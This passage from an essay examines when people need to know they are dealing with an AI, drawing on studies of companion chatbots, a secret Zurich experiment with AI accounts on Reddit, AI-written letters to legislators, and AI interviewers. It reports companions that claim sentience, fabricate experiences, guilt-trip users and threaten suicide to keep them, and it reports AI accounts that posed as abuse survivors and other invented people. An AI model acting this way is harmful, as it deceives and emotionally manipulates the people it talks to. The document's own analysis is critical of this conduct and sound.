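Some of the young adults did treat their companions this way. One woman, lonely on a trip, sent her companion a photo of the place, and he recommended a Hunan restaurant nearby. When she later found it and asked how he had known, he said he had eaten there with colleagues on a business trip. She knew he was an AI and had made this up to suit his character, but she said that in that moment she "truly felt that I was no longer lonely".

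But the same woman wondered after every software update whether he was still himself, and whether he had ever really liked her. Four of the 16 thought they might one day share a reality with their companion, in this life or the next, which few readers expect of a character in a novel.

*Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) accepts that comparing chatbots to fiction is useful but denies that this resolves concerns about dependence and exploitation. A novel can make a reader cry, but a chatbot can also respond to a user who is about to leave by begging her to stay. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) also compare chatbots to fictional characters. They hold companies morally responsible for harm because companies can monitor how people use a chatbot and keep some control over it after release. Van der Rijt and colleagues would say that the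 make-believe itself offends the user's dignity.

Users may bear some responsibility too. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) considers people who believe that a chatbot is conscious because the belief makes it more entertaining, although they could easily accept that it is a machine without feelings. The paper does not excuse their belief. This seems fair if the app is honest about what it is, but less fair if the companion keeps insisting that it is real.

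### Whether knowing prevents attachment

People can become attached to an AI even when they know what it is. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The warmer versions joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences, while the colder ones were formal. The researchers assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

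In a four-week trial, people who talked to a warmer version of an AI felt about six points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than people who talked to a colder one, and about ten points more connected and understood. Over time, participants grew sadder about parting but felt less understood, with no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. They knew that they were talking to an AI, so disclosure at the start doesn't stop attachment from growing. The trial didn't test whether they would have become more attached if they had thought the AI was human.

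Many of Chen and Hiniker's participants, by contrast, said that their companions had made them happier or more confident. Unlike Kirk's participants, who were a cross-section of the public, they had chosen these relationships, often when they were lonely or under stress. Their accounts also can't show how they would have fared without a companion. One woman stopped using hers about two months after a break-up, once she was spending more time with friends.

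Telling people that an AI has no mind goes further than telling them that it is an AI. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited people at places such as fairs, shops and a museum and had them chat for 15 minutes with a Replika character called Jackie. Some first read that Jackie had a "deep mind and emotion", and others that it simulated warmth without any mind or emotion. Most were sceptical of Jackie as a companion. Reading that Jackie had a mind and emotion made people somewhat less sceptical that they could feel in step with it, but no less sceptical that it could inspire or improve them.

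The wording therefore had only a limited effect on first impressions. The effect might be larger or smaller for someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

### Repeated reminders

Some states now require companies to keep reminding users that a companion is not human. In New York, a companion chatbot must display this notice at least once a day, and also in conversations longer than three hours, according to the New York State Senate. California requires regular reminders for minors. Its law is one of the twelve compared in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

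The best argument for reminders is that some people can lose sight of what they know, like the man who thought his companion was real when he was depressed. Some users also want help breaking off a conversation. One student had to put her phone in a drawer to keep from texting her companion when she should have been studying.

But people can read a warning without acting on it. News Decoder's *How hard can it be to break up with a bot?* describes a 2017 review of 66 studies of warning labels on products such as cigarettes and alcohol. People noticed and understood the labels, but there was less evidence that they quit or cut back. Reminders that a chatbot is an AI may have even less effect, because most users already know.

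In an opinion paper from February 2026, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argue that reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could harm them. UW-Milwaukee summarises the paper in *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo point to several studies in which people formed strong attachments to chatbots despite knowing they weren't human. People may confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes them feel closer to it, so a reminder meant to weaken their attachment could strengthen it.

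They also fear that reminders will make isolated people feel more alone. In the most extreme case, a user told that her companion cannot be reached in this reality might consider suicide. They say that a young person who died by suicide wrote in a final message about wanting to join a chatbot. Two of the men Chen and Hiniker interviewed also imagined being with their companions after death, though neither linked this to a reminder.

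Laestadius and Campos-Castillo draw on earlier research and did not test reminders. Chen and Hiniker's interviews offer some direct evidence that reminders hurt. One man told them that it "feels really bad to suddenly realize" halfway through a chat that his companion is an AI. His distress is a reason to avoid reminders, but his remark also supports using them, because he could only "suddenly realize" something he had lost sight of.

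An 18-year-old woman's AI companion kept turning her down and telling her to love someone in the real world. This hurt her, but she kept pleading, and after three or four days the companion agreed to be with her.

These reminders are based on how long someone spends with a companion, but on the consent account, people need a fact when they are about to make a decision that depends on it. It might therefore be better to remind a user when she is about to buy an expensive subscription, or says she is giving something up for her companion's sake. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would probably object that she is most vulnerable in emotional conversations. But if she says she is in danger, she needs to know that no person is reading, just as someone writing to a support service would.

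Reminders can also spoil a story that a user has chosen. The man who felt so bad said that his companion's own remarks had reminded him she was an AI. A notice at the edge of the screen would have interrupted the role-play less than a girlfriend who steps out of character. Adults could reasonably be allowed to turn off even that notice, provided that the companion still answers truthfully if they sincerely ask what it is.

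### A known AI that says it loves or needs the user

A notice that a companion is an AI does not correct what the companion says about its own feelings. One companion in Chen and Hiniker's study insisted that it "truly existed" and that this was "simply the truth". Another told a woman who logged in after several years away that it had missed her. One user asked her companion whether he would find her if he came into the real world. He said he would, right away, and she concluded that "he probably really did love me."

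*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of people who had fallen into delusions while talking to chatbots. In all but one person's logs, the chatbot claimed to have emotions or presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too in its next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. These users were unusual, so the figures don't describe companion users in general. But the chatbots supported these users' belief that they had found a conscious machine, and a label identifying the chatbot as an AI would not have corrected that belief.

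Danaher would reply that if a companion consistently behaves as though it loves its user, the user is justified in treating that love as genuine. Yet companions can fail even this test. One companion, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, promised a woman, "I'll love you forever". After a safety update, it began to refuse intimate conversation. When she confronted it, it said it couldn't promise to stay the same because the company could change it at any time. A human lover's feelings can also change, but no third party can rewrite them overnight. The woman knew throughout that her companion was an AI, but not that its promise depended on decisions at the company.

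A companion that says it needs the user goes further than one that says it loves her, because it gives her a reason to do something for it. One woman had to swear every morning that she loved her companion, and he still said he didn't believe her. When a student mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion wondered aloud whether he would stop talking to her once his life improved. Another companion threatened to kill himself when a woman broke up with him. She knew that he wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her so much that she was afraid to try another AI relationship.

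Chen and Hiniker call such tactics "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship to benefit the product. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* likewise warns that chatbots made to seem needy can leave users feeling obliged to tend to them constantly. These tactics are wrong in a similar way to those of the anxious AI that bought the restaurant owner's van. Both appeal to someone's kindness on behalf of a sufferer who, as far as anyone knows, does not exist. But the owner thought she was being kind to a person, while the companion's user knows she is being kind to an AI and may be mistaken about whether it can suffer.

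A company may not have planned these messages. A user had based the companion that threatened suicide on a possessive character from a book, and a model trained on human writing can produce jealous messages without anyone asking for them. But the company can look for such messages and prevent them, and it earns money when they persuade users to stay. If it had good evidence that its companions really suffered when people left, that suffering would be a much more serious problem than whether to let the companions mention it.

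### New York's ban for minors

On 28 October 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law that restricts such claims when the user is under 18. She objected to chatbots "pretending to be their friend or more" (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*). The law lists a dozen kinds of unsafe feature and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

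The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bars a chatbot from suggesting to a minor that it is human, alive or experiencing human emotions. The chatbot also may not claim a personal relationship with the minor, make emotional appeals, or draw on personal matters the minor shared more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. The limit on memory makes sense if remembered details help persuade users that a companion cares. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

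The law regulates what the chatbot says and does, so it covers cases that a reminder would miss. A 14-year-old who knows her companion is an AI may still believe it will be lonely without her, and she has less experience than an adult with people who use affection to get their way.

But the ban also covers fictional characters. A chatbot that plays Juliet for a teenager studying Shakespeare could break the law by speaking as a girl in love, although nobody would be deceived. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State complained that an earlier draft applied to every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface. The final text renames these systems but defines them in almost the same words, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service.

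The same ban would be hard to justify for adults. One autistic man's companion told him that its family had also seemed to hate that it was autistic. The story was invented, but he said it let them relate to each other and helped his mental health. He could reasonably object if a legislature took this away for his own good. A narrower rule could forbid companions from claiming real feelings when a user sincerely asks, or pleading with a user who wants to leave. A companion could still play a jealous lover for a user who wanted one, but it would have to stop when she tried to cancel her subscription.

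## AI accounts arguing in a public forum

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts that argued with members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users. Unlike people who use companion apps, these members were not told that they were talking to an AI. People on the forum post an opinion they hold and ask others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they can award its writer a "delta". The researchers wanted to see how often an AI could earn one.

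### What the researchers did

According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), language models wrote sixteen possible replies to each post. Another model ranked the replies, and one of the accounts posted the top-ranked one after a random delay. For "generic" replies, the models saw only the post. For "personalised" replies, they also received a profile of the post's writer, in which a model had guessed the writer's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. A third kind of reply came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

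According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. The researchers' draft gave a success rate of 18% for personalised replies and 17% for generic ones, compared with about 3% for human commenters. But 137 deltas for 1,783 comments is less than 8%, so the higher rates evidently don't cover all the comments. Each AI reply had also been chosen over fifteen others, while the human figure presumably includes comments that people wrote quickly. Still, Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* notes that, according to the draft, users "never raised concerns" that an AI might be writing.

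Many of the accounts made up personal histories. One claimed to be a man whom a 22-year-old woman had sexually exploited when he was 15. Others posed as a trauma counsellor, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a former surrogate mother who argued against a ban on paid surrogacy. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. By the model's classification, 42.9% of the comments claimed some identity and 64.7% appealed to personal experience, but only 3.9% claimed formal credentials.

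The forum forbids undisclosed AI, and the researchers told its moderators about the study only after it had ended. They apologised for breaking the rule but said that disclosure would have made the study unworkable, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject's importance justified the breach. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their summary of the study, cites warnings that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion on an unprecedented scale.

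The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment in April 2025. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), they called the forum "a decidedly human space" and said they would have refused permission. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. Its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

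The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and the findings too important to suppress. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The researchers later decided not to publish.

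### Four possible wrongs

The researchers experimented on people without their consent, broke the forum's rule, lied about life histories and concealed that the accounts were AIs. Outraged critics did not always separate these complaints, but the lack of consent and the invented lives would have been wrong even if every account had been human. The forum's rule concerns only AI, so human accounts would not have broken it, but another forum might have no such rule.

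If the researchers had paid students to write the comments and told nobody about the study, the people the students argued with would still have been unwitting research subjects, and a model would still have searched their old posts for clues to their ethnicity and politics. The instructions for that model stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", although none of them had.

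The researchers' defence also conflates consent to a study with knowledge of AI status. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people consented to take part without learning whether they would talk to a human or an AI. People may argue differently when they know they are in a study, which is a reason to run an experiment on a real forum. But the team could have asked the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*).

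The forum's rule matters because members follow it and count on others to do the same. According to Dougherty, silence misleads when people expect anyone in that position to speak up. The rule created that expectation on r/changemyview, so a comment without an AI notice implied that a person had written it. The same comment wouldn't imply this on a site that welcomed bots. But the rule isn't itself a reason to want a forum without undisclosed AIs.

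An AI account wronged its readers by falsely claiming to have survived rape in order to win an argument, and a man who made the same false claim would wrong his readers in the same way.

Suppose a user has agreed to take part in research, the site has no rule about bots, and the comment contains no invented life story. One of the released comments comes close to this in its content. It argues that the United States could have extensive public transport, because "Size isn't the real issue" and both China and Russia run excellent railways across huge territories. The remaining question is what a reader loses by not knowing that an AI wrote such a comment.

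### Whether it matters who makes an argument

One could argue that she loses nothing, because the comparison with China and Russia is equally good or bad whoever makes it, and rejecting it because of its author would be a fallacy. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas wrote that in an ideal debate there should be "no force except that of the better argument." El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) quote this line in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* when they distinguish rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. They add that bioethicists have usually considered rational persuasion always permissible, because it respects people's capacity to reason.

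This view seems to fit the forum well, because members ask strangers to argue with them and don't know those strangers' names. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article likewise wrote that the effect comes from the words and that everybody on the forum uses a pseudonym anyway. Disclosure might even do harm if someone dismissed a good argument because it came from an AI and so kept a false belief.

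This is right about an argument that a reader can check in full, such as a proof, but few forum comments are like that. To assess the one about railways, the reader would have to find out how good Russian trains are and whether the comparison leaves out something important, such as how the governments paid for the lines. Usually she doesn't check, and trusts that the writer hasn't hidden opposing evidence. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that even rational persuasion can lead people astray when they lack a relevant fact.

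A reader's trust in a forum comment would be misplaced if someone had chosen the comment from sixteen drafts for its persuasiveness. But human campaigners also leave out awkward facts, and an AI could be instructed to present both sides. The reader would therefore learn more from being told how the comment was chosen than from being told that an AI wrote it.

### When the argument is someone's experience

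Many comments persuade by appealing to personal experience. When a woman writes that she has been a surrogate mother and that nobody exploited her, her experience is evidence only if she had it. A reader who knows that an AI wrote the comment knows that the story is false, so whether the writer is an AI affects how much weight the comment deserves.

Some testimony is so slight that readers may not notice they are relying on it. One AI account defended the political judgement of ordinary people by saying, "I've met construction workers who can break down complex social issues". Such workers surely exist, but the account had not met any.

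Invented testimony can also mislead readers about whole groups. Someone who has never met a black opponent of Black Lives Matter might read that account's comment to learn how such a man thinks, but would instead learn how a language model portrays one. Another reader of Retraction Watch asked whether an AI's "single Black parent" reflects actual single Black parents or a mixture of stereotypes and false statements about them.

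An AI can honestly report other people's experience, for instance by citing interviews with surrogates. The testimony argument is therefore a strong reason for an AI not to invent a life story, but a weaker reason for readers to know that they are dealing with an AI when it has invented nothing.

### When people count voices

People also read forums, petitions and letters to learn how many others hold a view. One comment in favour of railways shows that at least one person wants them, and a hundred may persuade a politician to act. An AI can write all hundred comments, each well argued and factually correct, and still give a false impression of how many people agree.

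People have already used much cruder software to fill a public forum with comments. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. According to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, a campaign against net neutrality produced more than eight million comments, and a single student in favour produced seven million with a script. Officials noticed because only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique.

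Language models remove that clue by wording each message differently. In 2020, Kreps and Kriner tested whether American state legislators would notice AI-written letters. They had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control, taxes and policing, and gave these to OpenAI's GPT-3 as examples. They sent roughly 7,200 legislators 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* reports that legislators answered 17.3% of the human letters and 15.4% of the AI ones.

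Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health. On policing, abortion and taxes, the rate for AI letters was only about four percentage points lower. Some of the AI letters had obvious flaws, such as one from "Rebecca Johnson", who called herself a single father. Current models rarely make such mistakes, so the gap would probably be smaller today. However, reply rates are only a rough measure of belief, because an office may send a polite answer to any letter that makes sense.

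Legislators need to know whether each letter comes from a constituent who holds the opinion in it, not who wrote the sentences. The students were human, but they wrote on both sides of each issue for an experiment, so a legislator who counted their letters as constituents' views would have been just as wrong as one who counted GPT-3's. But if a woman who opposes a new tax has an AI write her letter, the legislator would be right to count her as a voter who opposes it.

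Kreps and Kriner point out that the effort of writing to a legislator has traditionally shown how much an issue matters to the writer. A letter that took ten seconds to produce with AI shows less about how strongly its sender feels. They suggest that legislators rely more on polls and town meetings, which would measure opinion more reliably than putting AI labels on letters from people who may care a great deal but write badly.

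In the Zurich experiment, the AI accounts hardly distorted how many people seemed to hold a view in any one discussion. The 1,532 released comments were spread across 1,515 discussions, so the accounts almost never backed one another up. But the same operator could easily have made thirty accounts agree in a single thread.

### Arguing with something that can't change its mind

Someone who posts a view on r/changemyview offers to change it if she hears a good argument, and she may also hope to persuade the people who answer. If she spends an evening explaining to an AI account arguing about railways why its comparison fails, she thinks she is talking to someone who could come to agree with her, repeat her argument to a friend or vote differently. The account might concede a point, but its instructions would still have it argue against the next person's view.

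Strawson remarked that we can only pretend to reason with someone towards whom we take a purely objective attitude. The reverse happens when a forum user unknowingly argues with an AI account, because she is reasoning sincerely with something whose role is to influence her. A human opponent can also be stubborn or argue for fun, but she can hold him to what he said yesterday and ask him to take responsibility for it. The people behind the AI account could answer for what it says, but she doesn't know they exist.

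When someone asks a forum to test her opinion and an undisclosed AI account replies, how much the nondisclosure matters depends on what she does next. If she reads the comment, finds it useful and moves on, she got the test she asked for. She has more reason to complain with each reply she writes believing she might persuade someone. So the account has a reason to disclose that it is an AI before a long exchange, even if its first comment is accurate and contains no testimony.

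One operator could also hold that exchange with thousands of people at once. A newspaper owner already reaches more people than a reader who writes to the editor, but everyone can see that an editorial is one newspaper's opinion. When a single campaign argues through a thousand accounts with different names, people can't tell that they are all hearing from the same source. Labelling each account as an AI would correct the impression that a thousand people had joined the debate. To show that the accounts work together, the labels would also have to name the campaign.

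### Dennett on counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that AIs posing as humans threatened far more than individual debates. In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called them "counterfeit people" and "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He compared them to counterfeit money, and said societies have punished counterfeiting severely because it undermines trust.

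Dennett argued that we tend to treat anything that talks sensibly as a person, which he thought even experts could hardly resist. Powerful companies and governments can use this tendency to hold our attention, exploit our fears and talk us into policies that leave us open to more manipulation. Or we may become so distrustful that we stop paying attention and grow passive. In both cases, he argued, we lose the informed consent that democracy depends on. He wanted to outlaw making counterfeit people or passing them along, require hidden marks like those that protect banknotes, and impose "horrific penalties" on anyone who disabled the marks.

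Hidden AI accounts can make a forum's members distrust one another even if the AIs aren't especially persuasive. After the Zurich experiment, Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people on r/changemyview would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. A member who suspects every sympathetic or well-written comment will write fewer careful replies, including to real people. Hidden AIs therefore harm people who have done nothing wrong, as they did with Koko's volunteers.

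In *Counterfeit digital persons*, Schliesser (2023) doubts both the comparison with money and the claim about democracy. He argues that counterfeiting mainly threatened rulers, whose power depended on controlling the currency, and that false coins sometimes helped trade when real ones were scarce. He also doesn't think that actual democracies depend on citizens' informed consent. Parties, the press and interest groups partly make up for what voters don't know. He takes the risk of deception seriously but warns that fear of it could lead to a surveillance society in which everyone has to prove who they are.

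That warning applies especially to forums where people discuss abuse or illness under a pseudonym. A site that demanded a passport from every member would keep out many AIs, but also many of the people whose testimony is most valuable. Requiring operators to declare their AI accounts would leave everyone else's anonymity intact, although it would not stop operators willing to lie.

In a comment on Schliesser's post, Tim Worstall distinguishes false coins made of cheap metal from coins that contain the right metal but come from an unauthorised mint. The surrogate's invented story is like the first kind, because it lacks the value it appears to have. A sound argument about railways is more like the second, since it is worth as much as the same argument from a person. The comparison with money works best for letters to a legislator, because each letter is supposed to represent one voter and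 extra copies make the count worthless.

### Whether a label changes minds

If knowing that an AI wrote a political message affects how people judge it, a label saying so should change how persuasive they find it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024 for *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). Each participant read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the rest nothing about its author.

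On average, support for the policy rose by 9.74 points out of 100. It rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference between the AI label and no label was about a tenth of a point. The label did not significantly affect how accurate people found the message or whether they would share it. But older readers responded about three points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

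Gallegos's experiment tests a label better than the British chatbot experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, in which nearly everyone recognised the AI without being told. Only 31% of Gallegos's readers who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, while 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it. But the researchers deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views, called the AI an expert, and had it argue from evidence. The result may not hold for a personal story or for an issue on which people have strong views.

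Other studies have found that people react worse to AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label said an AI had written them. However, Gallegos and colleagues note that ratings of a political message don't reliably predict whether it changes minds. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that when 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model, their belief in the theories fell further if they thought they were talking to a human. Believing that an argument comes from an AI may therefore have a small effect on persuasion, or one that depends on the subject, rather than never having any effect.

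Labels seem to matter more for pictures than for written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which a label on an AI-made image reduced belief in the image's implied claim by about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. This makes sense if people treat photographs as testimony. A picture of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if someone photographed it there, whereas the strength of an argument for flood defences doesn't depend on who wrote it.

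Research from 2026 suggests that people benefit more from learning what an AI is trying to do than from learning that it is an AI. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner saying that it was an AI and others a warning that it flattered users, but the warnings did not reduce its influence. By contrast, in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, people who saw the chatbot's instructions moved about half as far towards its view, argued against it more in their heads and supported harsher penalties for the campaign behind it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a general warning before the conversation offered some protection.

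### A claim to know what changes no minds

People may have good reason to care that an AI argued for a policy even if a label saying so doesn't change their support for it, although these results seem to undermine the case for disclosure. They may overlook that reason, or consider the fact and reasonably decide that the argument still stands. Similarly, even the large drop in sales in the loan calls did not show that customers had good reason to care.

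An average can also hide opposite reactions, since some people may trust an expert AI more than a human campaigner and others less. Even if nobody's view of the policy changed, the experiments mostly measured that view, not the other decisions people make on a forum. Gallegos's readers could not write back, so the study can't show whether they would have spent an evening trying to convince an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had to complete at least two rounds of conversation, whereas people on a forum can ignore an account as soon as they learn it is an AI.

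On the consent account, the important decision is whether to take part in the conversation. The moderators said that people don't come to r/changemyview to discuss their views with AI. If a member would have refused to do so, the account's AI status was a deal-breaker, even if the argument would have convinced her anyway. The forum's existing rule on AI gave the researchers reason to expect such refusals. Bromwich and Millum's view therefore implies that her agreement to the exchange was invalid, though not that her new opinion is.

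A legislator who reads fifty letters against a tax and then learns that one script wrote them all may still think the tax is a bad idea, but she would be wrong to tell her colleagues that fifty of her constituents oppose it. Some laws already require bots to identify themselves when they try to influence an election. To be useful to her, a notice would also have to include who sent the letters and how many voters had asked for them.

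## Job interviews and medical questions put by an AI

The members of r/changemyview had come to argue with people, but someone who has to explain a gap in her employment, or tell a clinic how much she drinks, may prefer not to talk to a person. If so, she has as much reason to want to know she is talking to an AI as someone who would refuse to talk to one.

### An AI recruiter called Anna

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI introduced itself as Anna, the firm's "AI recruiter", and said that a human recruiter would review the recording and make the final decision. The invitation had not mentioned an AI, so applicants assigned to the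 AI learned this only when the call began. About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and the system failed in another 7%.

When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI. The choice page told them that they could schedule an AI call "at your convenience" but would have to fit in with a human recruiter's availability, so the figure doesn't show that four in five people would rather talk to a machine. Jabarian and Henkel suggest that convenience may be the main reason for the choice. They add in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that applicants may have expected an AI to be fairer and to ask everyone the same questions. Still, most of these applicants evidently did not value a human interviewer enough to wait for one.

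The AI interviews also led to more jobs. Human recruiters, who made every hiring decision, offered jobs to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70% of those assigned to a person, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to be in it a month later. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the people hired were no less productive. The AI typically covered nine of the fourteen topics in the recruiters' guide, compared with five in human interviews, though most of the firm's recruiters had expected its interviews to be worse. Human recruiters covered fewer topics partly because they more often cut an interview short when an applicant failed to meet a requirement.

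In a survey that only 14% of invited applicants completed, people were about equally satisfied with AI and human interviews, though they found the AI less natural. Among those interviewed by the AI, 3.3% felt that the recruiter had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6% of those interviewed by a person. A woman whose last interviewer asked when she planned to have children might be relieved to learn that her next one is an AI. These results all come from one company and one kind of job, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out, and applicants for a senior post might expect a human interviewer.

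Another experiment with jobseekers found the opposite reaction. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports that 4,562 jobseekers were about a quarter less likely to take part when they learned that an AI would match them with employers than when they thought a human would, or heard nothing about it. Their reactions were consistent with beliefs about how good the matches would be, what information the AI would use and how many rivals they would face. The pattern was strongest among people with a scientific or technical background, so it was probably not just dislike of the unfamiliar. The two experiments differ in many ways, but it may be important that the AI in the second did the matching, while Anna asked questions and left the decision to a person.

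### Admitting embarrassing things

People may speak more freely to a machine because they think nobody is judging them. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested this in *It's Only a Computer* (2014) with an animated interviewer designed for health screening. They told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer, and others that a person in another room controlled it and could see and hear them. Regardless of what participants had been told, a person controlled it in some interviews and a computer in the rest.

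Participants who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of revealing things about themselves and tried less hard to make a good impression. Whether a person was really in control made no difference to either measure. USC Today reports that people were also more honest about embarrassing symptoms when they thought no human was observing. However, the researchers excluded anyone who did not believe what they had been told about who was in control. This and other exclusions left only 154 of the 239 people recruited.

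Recent studies mostly ask people how they feel about talking to an AI, and the answers vary. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), people who kept a diary with an AI health system wrote about things they would not normally have shared with others, such as a relative's death. One said they felt comfortable "because it is not an actual person". In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025), 44 participants saw no great difference between what they would tell a chatbot and what they would tell a human, 14 found it easier to confide in the chatbot, and six preferred a human. Most respondents in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) were at least as comfortable discussing topics such as money and crime with an AI as with a human, but few were more comfortable.

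Some people feel judged by chatbots too, according to *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a paper on conversational software. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) found that some people felt less pressure without a human listener, but some also gave shallower answers because they felt no obligation to explain themselves. A job applicant who gives shallower answers could miss out on an offer.

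The 2014 experiment also included the reverse of an AI passing as human. Some participants talked about themselves believing that only a computer was listening, when a person was operating it. A clinic that did this to its patients would seriously wrong them, even if they all normally preferred human company.

### Lying to a chatbot

It is also easier to lie when nobody seems to be judging. In an essay for The Conversation, the Oxford ethicist and doctor Dominic Wilkinson imagines a patient waiting for a non-urgent operation. A hospital chatbot asks whether her symptoms have got worse. They haven't, but she is tempted to say yes to move up the list, since "it's not as if this is a real person". Hospitals in Britain's National Health Service already use chatbots to check who still needs a place on a waiting list and who should have priority.

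Wilkinson cites an experiment from *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018) in which people at home in Switzerland each tossed a coin ten times in private and earned two francs for every win they reported. Honest reports would average about 50% wins. People who reported to a person by phone claimed wins on about 54% of their tosses, and people who filled in an online form claimed about 62%. If nobody under-reported their wins, the phone group misreported about 7.6% of their losing tosses and the online group about 23.4%. The experimenters received the results either way, so the difference seems to come from having a person there at the moment of the lie.

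This gives a hospital a motive to pass its chatbot off as a nurse. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, found that people behaved less unethically towards an AI with humanlike features. But when Maréchal and colleagues had an automated phone line play recordings of the experimenters' voices, people cheated about as much as they did on the form. They presumably knew that no person was on the line, so humanlike features may not be enough unless the hospital also makes patients believe they are dealing with a person.

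Wilkinson doubts that anyone can wrong a chatbot by lying to it, but he points out that a patient who lies her way up the list unfairly displaces somebody else. This supports the hospital's argument. If the patient tells the truth because she thinks a nurse is asking, concealing the AI has deprived her only of a chance to jump the queue, which she had no right to do.

The hospital can't hide the AI only from people who would lie to it. Suppose the AI, posing as a nurse, also asks patients about alcohol before an anaesthetic. A woman who drinks a bottle of wine a night might admit it to a machine, but she tells the supposed nurse that she has two glasses at weekends, and the false answer could endanger her. Another patient tells the same "nurse" that he has stopped taking his antidepressants, because he trusts her to be discreet about it. The AI puts every word into his record. If he had known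 he was talking to an AI, he would have had a reason to hold back.

Disclosure would make the woman say more and the man say less, so a study that measured only how much patients reveal on average might find no effect, even though knowing mattered to both. If the hospital showed that patients are usually more open with an AI, that would be a good reason to use one and tell them, but not to hide it, since patients are more open because they know they are talking to an AI.

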